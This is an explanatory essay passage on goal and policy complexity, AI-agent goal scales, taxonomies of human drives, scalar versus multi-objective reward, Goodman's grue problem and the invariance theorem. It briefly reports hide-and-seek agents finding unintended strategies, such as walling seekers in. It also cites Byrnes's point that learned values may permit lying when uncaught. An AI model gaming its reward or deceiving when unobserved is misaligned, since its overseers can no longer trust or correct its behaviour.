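Consider a track of five cells in a row, numbered from left to right. One cell has a mark, and the goal is to reach it. The agent can move left or right, and it starts in any of the other four cells with equal chance. The goal "reach the marked cell" is equally short wherever the mark is, since three bits are enough to pick out one of five cells. The policy complexity, calculated over the four starting cells, is not the same:

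| Marked cell | Best action | Policy complexity | Average number of moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (the end) | Right from 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 0 bits | 2.5 |
| 3 (the middle) | Right from 1 and 2, left from 4 and 5 | 1 bit | 1.5 |
| 2 | Right from 1, left from 3, 4 and 5 | 0.81 bits | 1.75 |

With the mark at the end, the agent can go right without knowing where it is. If the mark is in the middle, the agent goes right half the time overall, so p(right) is 1/2, but its choice in any given cell is certain. The logarithm is log₂(1 ÷ 1/2) = 1 in every cell, so the average is also 1. The agent has to know one yes-or-no fact, which is what side of the mark it is on.

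Wu and Sims average over all the states an agent visits, not just the ones where it starts. This makes no difference for a mark at the end or in the middle. For a mark in cell 2, it lowers the result from 0.81 to 0.59 bits, because the agent passes through more cells on the long side of the track, where it always goes left.

An agent can save this bit by taking more moves to reach the mark. Suppose the mark is in the middle of the track and the agent tosses a fair coin at every step to choose its direction, staying where it is if it bumps into the end. Its policy complexity is 0, and it will almost certainly reach the mark eventually, but it takes five moves on average instead of 1.5.

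Wu and Sims found the same kind of trade-off in simulations where agents learned to cross two small grids with dangerous squares. They varied the penalty for policy complexity but kept the grid's rewards the same. Agents with simpler policies earned less. When the layout changed, agents with a heavier penalty lost less at first but did worse in the end.

The researchers also propose that a decision takes longer when it departs further from the agent's usual mix of actions. The predicted delays were longest next to a cliff and in other places where a mistake had serious consequences. These predictions come from a formula the researchers wrote into the model, so the simulations can't confirm that people slow down in the same way.

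Policy complexity is the average amount of information about the situation that goes into one action, not the length of the policy. It cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of actions, so it is at most 1 bit for an agent that only goes left or right. If coin tosses determine the correct direction for each cell on a track of a million cells, a table of the directions takes about a million bits. The policy complexity is still only about 1 bit, the same as for the mark in the middle of five cells.

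The two measures can also differ for the same agent. On the five-cell track, every run to the mark repeats a single action, so execution complexity is low even when the mark is in the middle. A lamp that switches on and off according to a stored list of a thousand coin tosses has an execution complexity of about a thousand bits. If the state is whether anyone is in the room, the lamp's policy complexity is 0, because its switching does not depend on that.

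The term has at least one other use. Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025), in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, measure the complexity of a change in policy by how far it shifts the probabilities of what the agent will do and observe. Always going right has zero complexity by Wu and Sims's measure once it has become the agent's habit. If the agent had previously chosen each move by tossing a fair coin, Amir and colleagues would count the switch to always going right as a change of 1 bit per move. They suggest that agents with limited capacity should choose goals they can reach with small enough changes. In the opening of a chess game, for example, controlling the centre is a more useful goal than checkmate, because a player can usually plan only a few moves ahead.

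### A long goal with trivial behaviour

Complicated goals can also produce simple behaviour. Suppose a collector wants 1,000 particular books out of a million, chosen without any pattern. Specifying which books takes about 11,400 bits. If the collector has a button that delivers the next missing book each time, the best action is always to press it. Policy complexity is 0, and the action sequence is "press" repeated 1,000 times.

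The list is as long as before, but the machine behind the button now has to contain it. If the collector had to pick the books from library shelves instead, the list would show up in the collector's movements. The machine is an example of Simon's argument in reverse, because here the surroundings hide the complexity of the goal.

In hide-and-seek, an addition to the goal also sometimes had no visible effect. Baker and colleagues gave the hiders an extra reward for eating food while the whole team was out of sight. Whenever a hider ate the food, more appeared elsewhere in a central square. When the square was a fifth as wide as the play area, the hiders learned to build a shelter large enough to enclose it. When it was a quarter as wide, they ignored the food and built a small shelter for themselves. The reason differs from the collector's case, since training may well have missed a better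 policy. But in both cases, an observer could not have inferred part of the agent's reward from its behaviour.

### A scale of goal complexity

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, propose a six-level scale for the complexity of an AI agent's goals. Their other three scales cover autonomy, generality and efficacy (roughly how much an agent can affect the world). They apply the scales to four systems, including DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo and a Waymo self-driving car.

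| Level | What the agent does | Systems at this level |
|---|---|---|
| GC.0 | Pursues no goal | |
| GC.1 | Pursues a single goal fairly directly | |
| GC.2 | Pursues a single goal through a more complex sequence of actions | AlphaGo |
| GC.3 | Breaks a complex goal into subgoals and pursues them fairly directly | ChatGPT-3.5 |
| GC.4 | Balances and sequences many subgoals, which may be hard in themselves | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools, Waymo car |
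| GC.5 | Does all of this, generates its own goals without limit and interprets vague ones | |

The levels rank what an agent can do to pursue a goal. In hide-and-seek, agents that only ran and chased would be at GC.1. Agents that moved the ramps away, locked them and then built a shelter would be at GC.2, or at GC.3 if each of these steps counts as a subgoal. The reward was the same throughout, so the rise in level would be entirely due to skill. On the five-cell track, the agent would be at GC.1 wherever the mark was, although its policy complexity varies from 0 to 1 bit.

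In a footnote, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest the Kolmogorov complexity of a goal and the conditions for achieving it as one way to measure the goal. This would often rank systems differently from the GC levels. The collector with the button has a goal of 11,400 bits but is at GC.1, because it pursues that goal in the most direct way possible. The goal of winning at Go takes far fewer bits to describe, given the rules, but AlphaGo is at GC.2.

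The footnote also mentions the computing time and memory needed to achieve a goal, which fits the levels better. Another footnote gives the goal system at GC.0 a description length of effectively zero. That is reasonable for the goal system, but the behaviour of an agent without a goal can be as complex as a series of coin tosses.

The individual ratings are sometimes hard to follow. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel put ChatGPT-3.5 at GC.3 because it responds sensibly to many complicated requests, but they also say it lacks the reasoning needed to break complex requests into subtasks, which is the ability that defines GC.3.

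The scale is more useful for its intended purpose of helping regulators and developers judge how hard it will be to check an agent's work. A person can check a program that summarises documents by comparing its summaries with human ones. A long plan that trades several aims against each other is much harder to check, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel recommend more advanced methods for agents that make such plans, including tools for examining their internal reasoning.

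But a low level doesn't guarantee predictable behaviour. In another of Baker and colleagues' games, the hiders only had to keep the seekers away from food and avoid a penalty for standing too close to the walls. The researchers expected them to build a large fort around the food. Instead, the hiders pushed the seekers into a corner before the seekers could move, and walled them in with boxes.

*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a more recent survey of ways to evaluate agents, uses "goal complexity" much as Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do. It treats goal complexity as one component of goal-directed behaviour and calls it intuitive but difficult to articulate. Its three criteria are whether the task breaks down into subtasks at different levels of abstraction, how many steps the plan needs, and how many objectives the agent has to balance. The third is close to counting drives, but none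 of them measures the length of the goal. Ranking goals by number of steps can even reverse their ranking by policy complexity. On the five-cell track, reaching a mark at the end takes more moves on average than reaching one in the middle, although the agent needs to know less to do it.

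## Human motives: how many drives there are

Philosophers and psychologists have counted between one and several dozen basic human motives. Since they were all describing humans, much of the disagreement comes from how they decided whether two motives were distinct.

### Counts from one to forty-four

The lowest count comes from psychological hedonism, the view that people ultimately want only pleasure and freedom from pain. Its defenders, such as the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, relied mainly on introspection and everyday examples. They explained the wish for food, friends or revenge by the pleasure each brings. Joseph Butler, an eighteenth-century bishop, objected that people who didn't already want food or revenge would get little pleasure from either. If he was right, the hedonists' count is too low, because it leaves out many desires that must exist before satisfying them can bring much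 pleasure.

In the 1940s and 1950s, the psychologist Clark Hull also arrived at a single drive, but through experiments on animals. In his theory, hunger, thirst and pain all add to one general drive, which makes an animal more active. The strength of a response is this drive multiplied by the strength of the habit behind it. Hunger and thirst lead to different actions because each produces its own internal signal, and the animal learns different habits for each signal. Hull's theory therefore has a single drive only if we count what gives actions their force, since several signals give them direction.

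In *Can Sociology and Social Psychology Dispense with Instincts?* (1924), the psychologist William McDougall saw finding the nature and number of people's native impulses as a prime task of psychology, and compared it to an anatomist's work of listing the muscles. He used the emotion that goes with each impulse to help identify it. Perlego's *instinct theory* gives pairs such as flight with fear, combat with anger and repulsion with disgust, and puts his total at fourteen. Other summaries give thirteen, and McDougall revised the list over the years. This method makes it hard to identify an impulse that has no distinctive feeling, however strongly it moves people.

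Henry Murray studied about fifty young men at Harvard in the 1930s and described 44 "variables of personality". About twenty of these were openly expressed needs, such as achievement and dominance, and the rest included hidden needs and general traits. Abraham Maslow grouped human needs into five kinds: physiological needs, safety, love, esteem and self-actualisation (fulfilling one's potential). He wrote that a list of physiological needs alone could be almost any length, depending on how specifically one described them.

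The neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp looked for drives by electrically stimulating animals' brains. He counted an emotional system where stimulating a deep brain region produced a coherent pattern of behaviour, such as attack or flight. He found seven, which he called seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, panic and play. He classed hunger and thirst as bodily feelings instead, and the same seeking system drives an animal to look for food or water.

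Steven Reiss arrived at sixteen basic desires, including power, curiosity, order, family, vengeance and eating, by applying factor analysis to questionnaire answers. Factor analysis looks for groups of questions whose answers rise and fall together across people. The first published analysis gave fifteen desires, and Reiss later added saving.

### The sorting task

Talevich, Read and colleagues (2017), in *Toward a comprehensive taxonomy of human motives*, tried to cover all the earlier lists. They collected 161 motives and asked people to sort them on a computer into groups of similar ones. Sorting took about 45 minutes, whereas rating every pair for similarity would have required 12,880 judgements from each person and might have taken 11 hours. The 489 people who sorted the whole list were all in the United States, and nearly half came from one university's psychology subject pool.

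The researchers counted how often people had put each pair of motives in the same group. A clustering program then started with 161 separate motives and repeatedly merged two groups, each time choosing the merger that left the least variation within groups. The resulting tree can be cut at different heights to give any number of groups from 161 down to 1.

Talevich and colleagues chose five heights, which gave 3, 9, 14, 25 and 44 groups of motives. The top three groups are meaning, communion (relations with other people) and agency (achievement and competence). The bottom 44 include "Avoid Effort", "Sexual Intimacy" and "Money & Wealth". The three senior researchers settled on the 44 after what they call a fair amount of discussion and debate. For the levels in between, they tried different numbers of dividing lines and kept those that gave the most meaningful groups.

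People sorted the motives by meaning, but motives with similar meanings can have different sources. Wanting revenge was grouped with making decisions for others. Power was placed under communion, although researchers usually associate it with agency, and Talevich and colleagues call this placement an apparent anomaly.

The starting list also limits what researchers can find with a sorting task. An earlier version of the study used 135 motives, few of them about avoiding things, so the researchers added more of that kind. Even the longer list has no entry for hunger or thirst, although the researchers use wanting water when thirsty as their example of a true motive rather than a step in a plan. The closest entry is being physically healthy, which mentions eating nutritious foods.

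| Theory | Number of motives | Main method |
|---|---|---|
| Psychological hedonism | 1 | Introspection and argument |
| Hull | 1 general drive with many sources | Experiments on animals |
| Maslow | 5 | Theory |
| Panksepp | 7 | Brain stimulation in animals |
| McDougall | 13 or 14 | Matching impulses to emotions |
| Reiss | 16 | Factor analysis of questionnaires |
| Murray | About 20 needs among 44 variables | Theory and close study of individuals |
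| Talevich and colleagues | 3, 9, 14, 25 or 44 | Sorting task and clustering |

### Bernard's collection of instincts

For *Instinct* (1924), the sociologist Luther Lee Bernard and his assistants searched nearly 500 books and periodicals for anything the writers called an instinct. They found 5,684 mentions of specific instincts, which Bernard sorted into 1,594 types. One was an instinct to avoid eating apples from one's own orchard. When he added general groups of instincts, vague ones and "instinctive" attitudes, he had 14,046 mentions of 5,759 types, from 412 authors. Bernard joked that collecting instincts seemed to have no law of diminishing returns, since the list kept growing almost as fast as he read.

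Bernard had the same trouble with grouping that Talevich and colleagues had much later. The writers referred to 849 types of instinct in the plural, such as "criminal instincts". He combined similar types to reduce these to 504, then to 325, but he thought the last step had gone too far. One of his groups contained "bad", "debased" and "undesirable" instincts, which may have little in common.

Bernard began this work after trying to classify criminals by McDougall's instincts, which convinced him that those instincts were really habits. He mainly objected that writers named an instinct after the result it served. An animal that fights for a mate probably uses the same nerves and muscles as one that fights for its life, but Bernard found lists that counted these as separate instincts. He wanted to classify instincts by tracing the nerve pathways behind them, but conceded that nobody yet knew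 how.

McDougall faced a similar objection from the philosopher John Dewey, who denied that there were separate instincts. Dewey pointed out that every classification serves some purpose, that writers disagreed about the list, and that some had used a single instinct to explain everything. McDougall replied that a classification made for a good purpose can still be valid, and that bad lists are a reason to make better ones.

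McDougall was right that disagreement over the number of instincts doesn't prove there is nothing to count. But nobody had found where one instinct ends and the next begins, as an anatomist can with muscles. According to the psychologist Richard Herrnstein, the concept of instinct quickly fell into disrepute in American psychology.

### Criteria for telling two drives apart

Under the criterion of separate satiation, two drives are distinct if satisfying one leaves the other unsatisfied. Hunger and thirst meet this criterion, since a dry meal doesn't quench thirst. But the criterion also divides hunger into several drives. Diners who can't eat any more meat may still want dessert, and an animal that has eaten enough may still look for salt. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* studies the appetite for salt on its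 own. If every nutrient with its own appetite counts, hunger alone could count as a dozen drives. A miser's wish for money may never be satisfied, so we can't use the criterion to decide whether it is distinct from a wish for power.

The number of drives found by counting neural circuits may depend on where in the brain one looks. In *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, Keramati and Gutkin (2014) describe how the hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain, receives separate hormonal signals about fat, carbohydrate and hunger. The same hormones also act on dopamine neurons in the midbrain, which are thought to carry a signal for learning from reward. The brain therefore has several circuits that detect needs, but perhaps only one through which those needs affect learning. Panksepp's seeking system similarly combines hunger and thirst,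 which are separate drives under the satiation criterion.

Reiss's factor analysis counts desires as separate when they vary independently between people. Order and company are separate, for example, if people who love order are no more or less likely than others to love company. The method misses any drive that everyone has to the same degree. Nearly everyone who is short of air will fight for it about equally hard, so a questionnaire would show no factor for breathing. The method also merges drives that vary together. If one gene strengthened both hunger and thirst, and nothing else made people differ in either, the two would form a single factor even though eating still wouldn't relieve thirst.

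The remaining criterion is whether drives conflict when a person makes a choice. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz distinguished ten human values, later nineteen, and arranged them in a circle with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones on opposite sides. Power, for example, is opposite universalism, or concern for everyone's welfare. But a conflict doesn't always require two drives. A hungry person with money for only one dish may struggle to choose between soup and bread, although both satisfy hunger. And two drives that never compete, because the same actions always satisfy both, would count as one by this criterion.

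The same list of motives can be grouped differently depending on what people are asked about them. Talevich and colleagues mention an earlier study that asked people how important each of 56 motives was to them. When the researchers grouped the motives by these ratings, motives with similar meanings did not end up together. Judgments of similarity reflect how people understand motives, and ratings of importance reflect how much effort they would put into each, so there is no reason to expect the same number of groups from both.

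### Innate drives and acquired goals

A count of human drives also depends on whether it includes learned goals. Steven Byrnes models the difference between innate drives and learned goals in *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 10. The alignment problem*. He is writing about future AI that works like a brain, but he bases the model on people and animals. One part of the brain, the steering subsystem, contains the innate drives and produces reward signals. Another part learns from experience which thoughts and plans are likely to lead to reward. It gives each a value, and the brain keeps the plans with high values and discards the others.

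A person could have twenty innate drives and thousands of values learned through them. For example, sugar triggers an innate reward in a child. The child learns to value ice cream, then the sound of the ice-cream van, and eventually the coins that buy the ice cream. The coins now motivate the child, although the child has no innate drive for coins.

The same innate drives can produce different learned values. In one of Byrnes's examples, a history of being punished for lying fits both "lying is bad" and "getting caught lying is bad". Two children with the same drives and punishments could therefore grow up with different goals. The difference would appear only when one of them could lie without getting caught.

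It is often hard to tell which motives are innate. Byrnes says he doesn't know whether people's desires for power, influence and knowledge are innate, because they are useful for almost any other goal. He makes the same point about staying alive. Some people want to live because they enjoy life, while an exhausted novelist may want to live only until the book is done. We could tell these motives apart by checking whether the desire to live persists after the book is finished, but even that test can mislead, because a learned goal may outlast its original purpose. The psychologist Gordon Allport called this functional autonomy, and his examples included a retired sailor who still longs for the sea.

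Some researchers include the distinction in their definition of a motive. *Psychometric Analysis of a Postulated Set of Evolved Human Motives* defines motives as evolved mechanisms that pursue goals over a fairly short time, guided by dopamine. This definition excludes pain avoidance because it is too reflexive, and autonomy and self-actualisation because they depend too much on conscious thought. It therefore removes self-actualisation, Maslow's highest need, from the count without any new evidence about how strongly people feel it.

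### Hunger and thirst as one quantity or two

A small calculation shows how much the number of drives depends on the rule for counting. Let h be an animal's hunger and t its thirst, each measured from 0 upwards. Suppose its utility function is

U₁ = −(h + t)

U₁ depends only on the total h + t, so the animal is equally well off with h = 8 and t = 0, h = 4 and t = 4, or h = 2 and t = 6. This total is a linear combination of h and t, a quantity of the form ah + bt where a and b are fixed numbers. Since U₁ depends on only one linear combination, by this rule the animal has one drive.

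A second animal has the utility function

U₂ = −(h² + t²)

In the same three states, U₂ is −64, −32 and −40. No single linear combination ah + bt determines U₂, because U₂ would then be constant along any straight line on which ah + bt is constant, and h² + t² changes along every straight line. U₂ therefore depends on two linear combinations, for example h and t themselves.

The rule extends to any number of variables. In each state, we list how quickly utility changes as each variable increases. For U₁, the list is always (−1, −1). For U₂, it is (−2h, −2t), whose direction varies from state to state. The number of independent directions among these lists is the number of linear combinations of the variables that the utility function depends on.

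The animals also behave differently. With h = 2 and t = 6, the second animal gains 3 by reducing its hunger by one unit and 11 by reducing its thirst by one unit, so it drinks first. With the numbers reversed, it eats first. The first animal gains 1 either way, so it has no reason to attend to its more urgent need first.

However, the first animal has two drives by the satiation criterion, even though it has one by linear combinations. When its hunger reaches 0, more food is useless to it, but water is still worth having.

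The count of linear combinations also depends on the scales used for hunger and thirst. If we measure hunger by H = h² and thirst by T = t², the second animal's utility becomes −(H + T), which needs only one combination. Hunger has no obvious natural scale. Researchers might use hours since the last meal, calorie deficit or a rating from 1 to 10, and these needn't rise in proportion to each other.

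If we allow any function of h and t as a quantity, the count becomes meaningless, because every utility function then depends on just one quantity, namely itself. For example, if we define q = h² + t², then U₂ = −q, which depends only on q. Similarly, a hedonist who defines pleasure as whatever people pursue gets a count of one that no observation could contradict.

### Combining bodily needs in one number

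Keramati and Gutkin use a function of this kind to explain how animals learn to look after their bodies. They represent the state of the body by variables such as temperature and blood sugar, each with a set point that the body tries to maintain. If d₁, d₂ and so on are the distances from the set points, the drive is

D = (d₁ⁿ + d₂ⁿ + … )^(1/m)

The reward for an action is the amount by which it reduces D. If the two distances are hunger and thirst, n = 1 and m = 1 give the first animal above, and n = 2 and m = 1 give the second.

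Keramati and Gutkin choose n > m > 1 so that one need affects the value of satisfying another. With n = 4 and m = 2, reducing an animal's hunger from 2 to 1 is worth 3 if it isn't thirsty, about 1.5 if its thirst is 2, and about 0.5 if its thirst is 4. This pattern fits evidence that hunger inhibits sexual behaviour and that a lack of calcium reduces the appetite for phosphorus. But the fit is weaker support for the model than a successful prediction would be, because they chose n and m to produce such effects.

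They also prove that seeking reward and keeping the body stable are the same aim, as long as the animal discounts the future. A version with separate time steps shows why. Let D₀ be the drive at the start, D₁ the drive one step later, and so on, and let γ be the discount factor. The total discounted reward is

(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + …
= D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

D₀ is fixed, so the animal maximizes its total reward by minimizing the discounted sum of later drives. If γ is 1, the terms cancel as they do in reward shaping, and the total depends only on the first and last states. An animal that nearly starves and then recovers would then get as much reward as one that eats regularly.

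The theory also accounts for behaviour that was a problem for Hull. In one experiment, animals received a daily injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature, always after the same cue. Over eight days the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the cue came without the injection, and their temperature rose above normal. Someone who saw only that day might think the animals had a separate drive to be hot. In Keramati and Gutkin's simulation, an agent whose only drive is to keep its temperature normal learns the same response.

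Taste is harder to explain this way. In another experiment, thirsty animals learned to peck a key that delivered water to the mouth, but not one that delivered it straight to the stomach. Yet they stopped seeking water after the same total amount, whichever way it arrived. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that an animal uses taste to estimate how much a drink or a meal will reduce its needs. On this view, saccharin is attractive because its sweetness makes the animal overestimate its food value, so a second drive isn't needed to explain the attraction.

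But for very rich foods, they add a separate term to the reward, which makes the simulated animal keep eating past its set point. That term works like an additional drive for taste. Overeating could therefore come from two drives, or from one drive with a mistaken estimate of the food's nutritional value. An experimenter might distinguish these by letting the animal learn that a food has no nutritional value and seeing whether its appetite for that food fades.

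### The dispute over a single reward

A similar question divides researchers in reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards. The slides *Reward 2022* (2022) attribute to Richard Sutton and Michael Littman the hypothesis that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected total of a single number the agent receives. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) goes further, proposing that intelligence and its associated abilities serve to maximise reward.

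In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022) replied to Silver and colleagues that one number per step is too little, and argued for rewards with a separate number for each objective. They first had to show that Silver and colleagues meant a single number, because the main hypothesis doesn't include that detail. They pointed out that Silver and colleagues define reward that way and mention weighted combinations of objectives among the goals it can represent. Silver and colleagues also regard methods with several objectives as solutions to special cases.

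A weighted sum of drives can't represent every preference. Suppose an animal can spend the afternoon in one of three places. The first relieves hunger by 10 units and thirst by 0, the second relieves hunger by 0 and thirst by 10, and the third relieves each by 4. If the weights are w for hunger and 1 − w for thirst, the three places are worth 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. One of the first two values is always at least 5, so no weights will make the animal choose the third place. It will choose that place if its reward is the smaller of the two amounts of relief, so a single number is still enough here, though it isn't a weighted sum.

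If the animal eats and drinks in many small steps, the reward for each mouthful depends on how much it has already eaten and drunk, because the smaller of the two totals is not a sum of separate rewards for each mouthful. The animal's state must therefore include a record of both totals. In Keramati and Gutkin's model, the body keeps that record. Although the reward is one number, the agent can't calculate it without tracking each need separately.

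Separate numbers also help when priorities change. Suppose an animal has learned only that a valley is worth 6 in total. If thirst becomes more important, the animal has to learn the valley's value again. If it has learned that the valley offers 5 units of food and 1 of water, it can calculate the new value at once. So an agent has reason to store several numbers even if one would be enough to rank its options at any given moment.

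Some preferences can't be represented by a single number. An animal might always prefer less thirst, however hungry it is, and consider hunger only to break ties. If a utility function U represented this preference, then for each level of thirst, U would be higher without hunger than with it, leaving a gap between the two values. Gaps for different levels of thirst could not overlap, so each would contain a different fraction. But a continuous scale has more levels of thirst than there are fractions, so no such U exists.

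The proof works only if thirst can differ by infinitely fine amounts. A real animal can probably distinguish only a limited number of levels, in which case we could list its possible states in order of preference and number them. Maslow's hierarchy doesn't require this kind of preference either. If hunger matters only once thirst has reached zero, utility can be −t while the animal is thirsty and 1/(1 + h) when it isn't.

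For most agents with consistent preferences, one number can rank the options, but we can't tell from this how many drives went into that number. The stronger argument against a single reward is therefore about how agents learn and plan.

### Number of drives and length of description

The number of drives is also a poor guide to how long a goal system takes to describe. Suppose an animal's body already measures 100 deviations from healthy values, d₁ to d₁₀₀, and its utility is minus the sum of their squares. Counted by linear combinations, the animal has 100 drives. But the formula is hardly longer than it would be for two deviations, because stating the number of deviations takes only about seven bits.

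Suppose utility is minus a weighted sum of the same deviations, and each weight is an arbitrary whole number from 1 to 64. The animal has one drive, because this utility function depends on one linear combination. But each weight takes six bits to specify, so the whole list takes about 600 bits. This single drive therefore takes a long description, as does the machine that reproduces one random string.

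Splitting or merging drives needn't change the description length either. Writers in Bernard's collection mention separate instincts for the fear of cats, mice, precipices and snakes. Suppose someone fears 100 things that follow no pattern, each named by a word in a 10,000-word vocabulary. Specifying which things they are takes about 800 bits, whether we call this one drive to avoid danger, with a long list of dangers, or 100 separate fears.

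## Choosing even numbers: how vocabulary sets the length of a goal

The list of 100 unrelated fears takes about 800 bits because the vocabulary has a separate word for each fear. If the vocabulary also had a single word for the whole list, the list would take about 13 bits.

In an online discussion of whether AI systems' goals get simpler as the systems get smarter, a commenter gave the example of an AI choosing from the numbers 1 to 10. Its goal is to choose 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10. It then becomes more intelligent and acquires the concept "even", so its goal is now to choose an even number.

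Before the AI has the concept "even", it can store the goal as ten yes-or-no answers, one for each number, which takes 10 bits. Given that exactly five numbers are acceptable, there are only 252 possibilities, so about 8 bits are enough. If the AI has sixteen concepts that apply to numbers, including "even", and their codes are all the same length, it can specify the goal in four bits.

The acceptable choices are the same five numbers throughout. In the notation K(x | y), only y has changed. The commenter concluded that we learn more about the AI's ontology than about its goal from this kind of shortening.

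The figure of 4 bits also leaves out the space needed to store the vocabulary. If the AI stores each of its sixteen concepts as ten yes-or-no answers, the vocabulary takes up 160 bits. Each use of a concept saves 6 bits, so the savings exceed the storage after 27 uses, which the AI could plausibly reach if it also uses the vocabulary for its beliefs. Adding concepts can make the goal longer. With 1,024 concepts and codes of equal length, "even" takes 10 bits, as many as the original list.

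The two versions of the goal differ outside the original range. If someone adds the number 12, the concept "even" covers it, but the list doesn't.

### "Even" and "bleven"

"Even" seems a better concept than one that covers five randomly chosen numbers, but it is hard to justify this by description length. The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised the problem in the late 1940s with the invented word "grue". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Projectibility* uses a version with the date set at 2010, in which an object is grue if it is green and observed before 2010, or blue and not observed before 2010.

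In 2009, every emerald examined so far was both green and grue. People who generalised with "green" expected the next emeralds to be green, but "grue" would have led them to expect blue ones. The next emeralds were green, but if we move the date in the definition of "grue" to 2050, both words again fit all the evidence. To learn from examples, we therefore need to distinguish predicates that we can extend to new cases, which Goodman called projectible, from those that we can't (*Nelson Goodman*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

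A similar word for numbers is "bleven", which is true of even numbers up to 6 and odd numbers above 6. From 1 to 10, the bleven numbers are 2, 4, 6, 7 and 9. An observer who has only seen the AI choose among the numbers 1 to 6 can't tell whether it wants even numbers or bleven ones. If the observer prefers the shorter description, their prediction for numbers above 6 depends on their language.

To compare lengths, imagine two languages of sixteen words each. Both have a word for "above 6", but one has "even" where the other has "bleven". A description is either one word or two. A two-word description reverses the first word's answer wherever the second word applies. Specifying the number of words takes one bit, and each word takes four.

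| Goal | Acceptable numbers | Length in the language with "even" | Length in the language with "bleven" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose an even number | 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 | 5 bits | 9 bits |
| Choose a bleven number | 2, 4, 6, 7, 9 | 9 bits | 5 bits |

"Even" and "bleven" have definitions of the same form when each is defined in terms of the other. An English speaker defines "bleven" as "even up to 6, and not even above 6", while a speaker of the other language defines "even" as "bleven up to 6, and not bleven above 6". An English speaker therefore can't call "bleven" artificial just because its definition mentions the number 6.

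Speaks (2006), in *Goodman's new riddle of induction*, lists three possible faults in "grue": it refers to a time or place, it violates some limit on how words can be defined, or it picks out an unnatural property. Rejecting every concept with the first fault would also exclude useful scientific ones. *Projectibility* gives the example of events within 30 milliseconds of the big bang, which refers to a particular time but can appear in good cosmology. A limit on definitions doesn't help unless we already know which words are basic, since "green" can be defined from "grue" and "bleen" just as those words can be defined from "green" and "blue".

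Goodman answered that people have used "green" in many past predictions that held up, and haven't used "grue" this way. This explains why we prefer "green", but speakers with a different history could have a different preference.

Another answer is that some ways of describing things are neutral. *The New Riddle of Induction*, a forum post on colour words, proposes that a neutral perspective exists, though an agent can't be certain that its own is neutral. For numbers, we could appeal to a physical test. We can tell whether a pile of stones is even by removing two at a time and seeing whether one is left over. To tell whether it is bleven, we must also check whether it started with more than six stones.

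This test favours "even" when the numbers count things, but it doesn't apply when they are only labels. If the AI has to choose one of ten numbered doors, someone can swap labels 7 and 8, and labels 9 and 10. The doors that had even numbers now have bleven ones, and nothing else about them has changed.

### The invariance theorem

Universal computers can disagree about the length of a description only to a limited extent. Let K_U(x) and K_V(x) be the Kolmogorov complexity of x on two universal computers, U and V. According to the invariance theorem, there is a constant c such that, for every x,

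|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c

The constant c depends on the two computers but not on x. Müller proves the theorem in a few lines in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*. Since U is universal, there is a program e that makes U behave like V. If we put e in front of V's shortest program for x, U will output x, so K_U(x) is at most K_V(x) plus the length of e. The same argument works in the other direction, with a program that makes V behave like U. If we choose the shortest emulator in each direction, we can take c to be the length of the longer one.

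The languages with "even" and "bleven" are much too limited to be universal computers, but they work in a similar way. Each goal takes 4 more bits to describe in the language that is less convenient for it.

Suppose c is 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes, which is far less than an interpreter for an everyday programming language needs. If "even" takes 4 bits on U and an arbitrary list takes 10, the theorem allows "even" to take 900 bits on V and the list to take 20. So we can't infer from the 6-bit difference on U which goal is shorter on V.

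The ranking is certain to stay the same only if the two descriptions differ in length by more than 2c bits, because moving from U to V could add up to c bits to the shorter one and remove up to c bits from the longer one. If c is 1,000, the difference has to be more than 2,000 bits.

The constant matters much less for large objects. Suppose the AI has to choose from the numbers 1 to 1,000,000. An arbitrary set of acceptable numbers takes about a million bits to describe in either of the small languages, while "even" still takes 5 bits in one and 9 in the other. Whether "even" is simpler than "bleven" depends on the language, but both are vastly simpler than almost any other set in either language. This would still be true if the constant were 1,000 bits.

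We can also ignore the constant if we make every comparison on the same computer. In the AI's own code, "even" takes 6 fewer bits than the list, but it may not be shorter in another agent's code.

Müller notes that researchers in AI and physics often deal with short strings, for which the constant can't be ignored. Even for long strings, we have to choose the computer before we see the string. To show why, he takes a string s of a million random bits and an ordinary computer, U_nice, on which s almost certainly has no short program. He then defines a second computer, U_bad. If its input is the single bit 0, it prints s. If the input starts with 1, it ignores the 1 and runs the rest as U_nice would.

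U_bad is universal because it can run any program for U_nice with one extra bit added. On U_bad, the machine whose only aim is to reproduce a random string has one of the shortest possible goals if that string is s. The theorem still holds, but c is now about a million, since a program that emulates U_bad on U_nice must contain the whole of s.

### Attempts to find a privileged computer

U_bad looks like a cheat, and Müller tried to explain why without relying on intuition. He noticed that it is easy for U_bad to emulate U_nice but hard for U_nice to emulate U_bad. If unnatural computers are generally hard to emulate, one could measure how natural a computer is by how easily other computers emulate it.

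Müller made this precise with a random walk among universal computers. If we feed a computer one bit in advance, it handles all further input as the original would after reading that bit, so it is in effect another computer. For instance, U_bad becomes U_nice after a 1. The walk continues with random bits, and each new computer must be universal. If the share of time spent at each computer settled down in the long run, these shares could serve as weights, and the weighted average over all computers would give a measure of complexity that didn't depend on any single one.

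Müller proved that the shares don't settle down. He constructed a series of universal computers M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on, in which Mᵢ becomes the next one after i random bits unless all i bits are 0. The chance of moving on is 1/2 at the first computer, 3/4 at the second and 7/8 at the third. The product of all the chances is about 0.29, so a walk that starts at M₁ has at least that chance of following the series forever. He compares the series to a computer virus, because each member emulates slightly modified copies of itself.

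The method does work for some restricted sets of computers, but someone has to choose the set. Müller also showed that if one set works, so does the set made by renaming all the outputs according to a fixed rule, as with the swapped labels on the doors.
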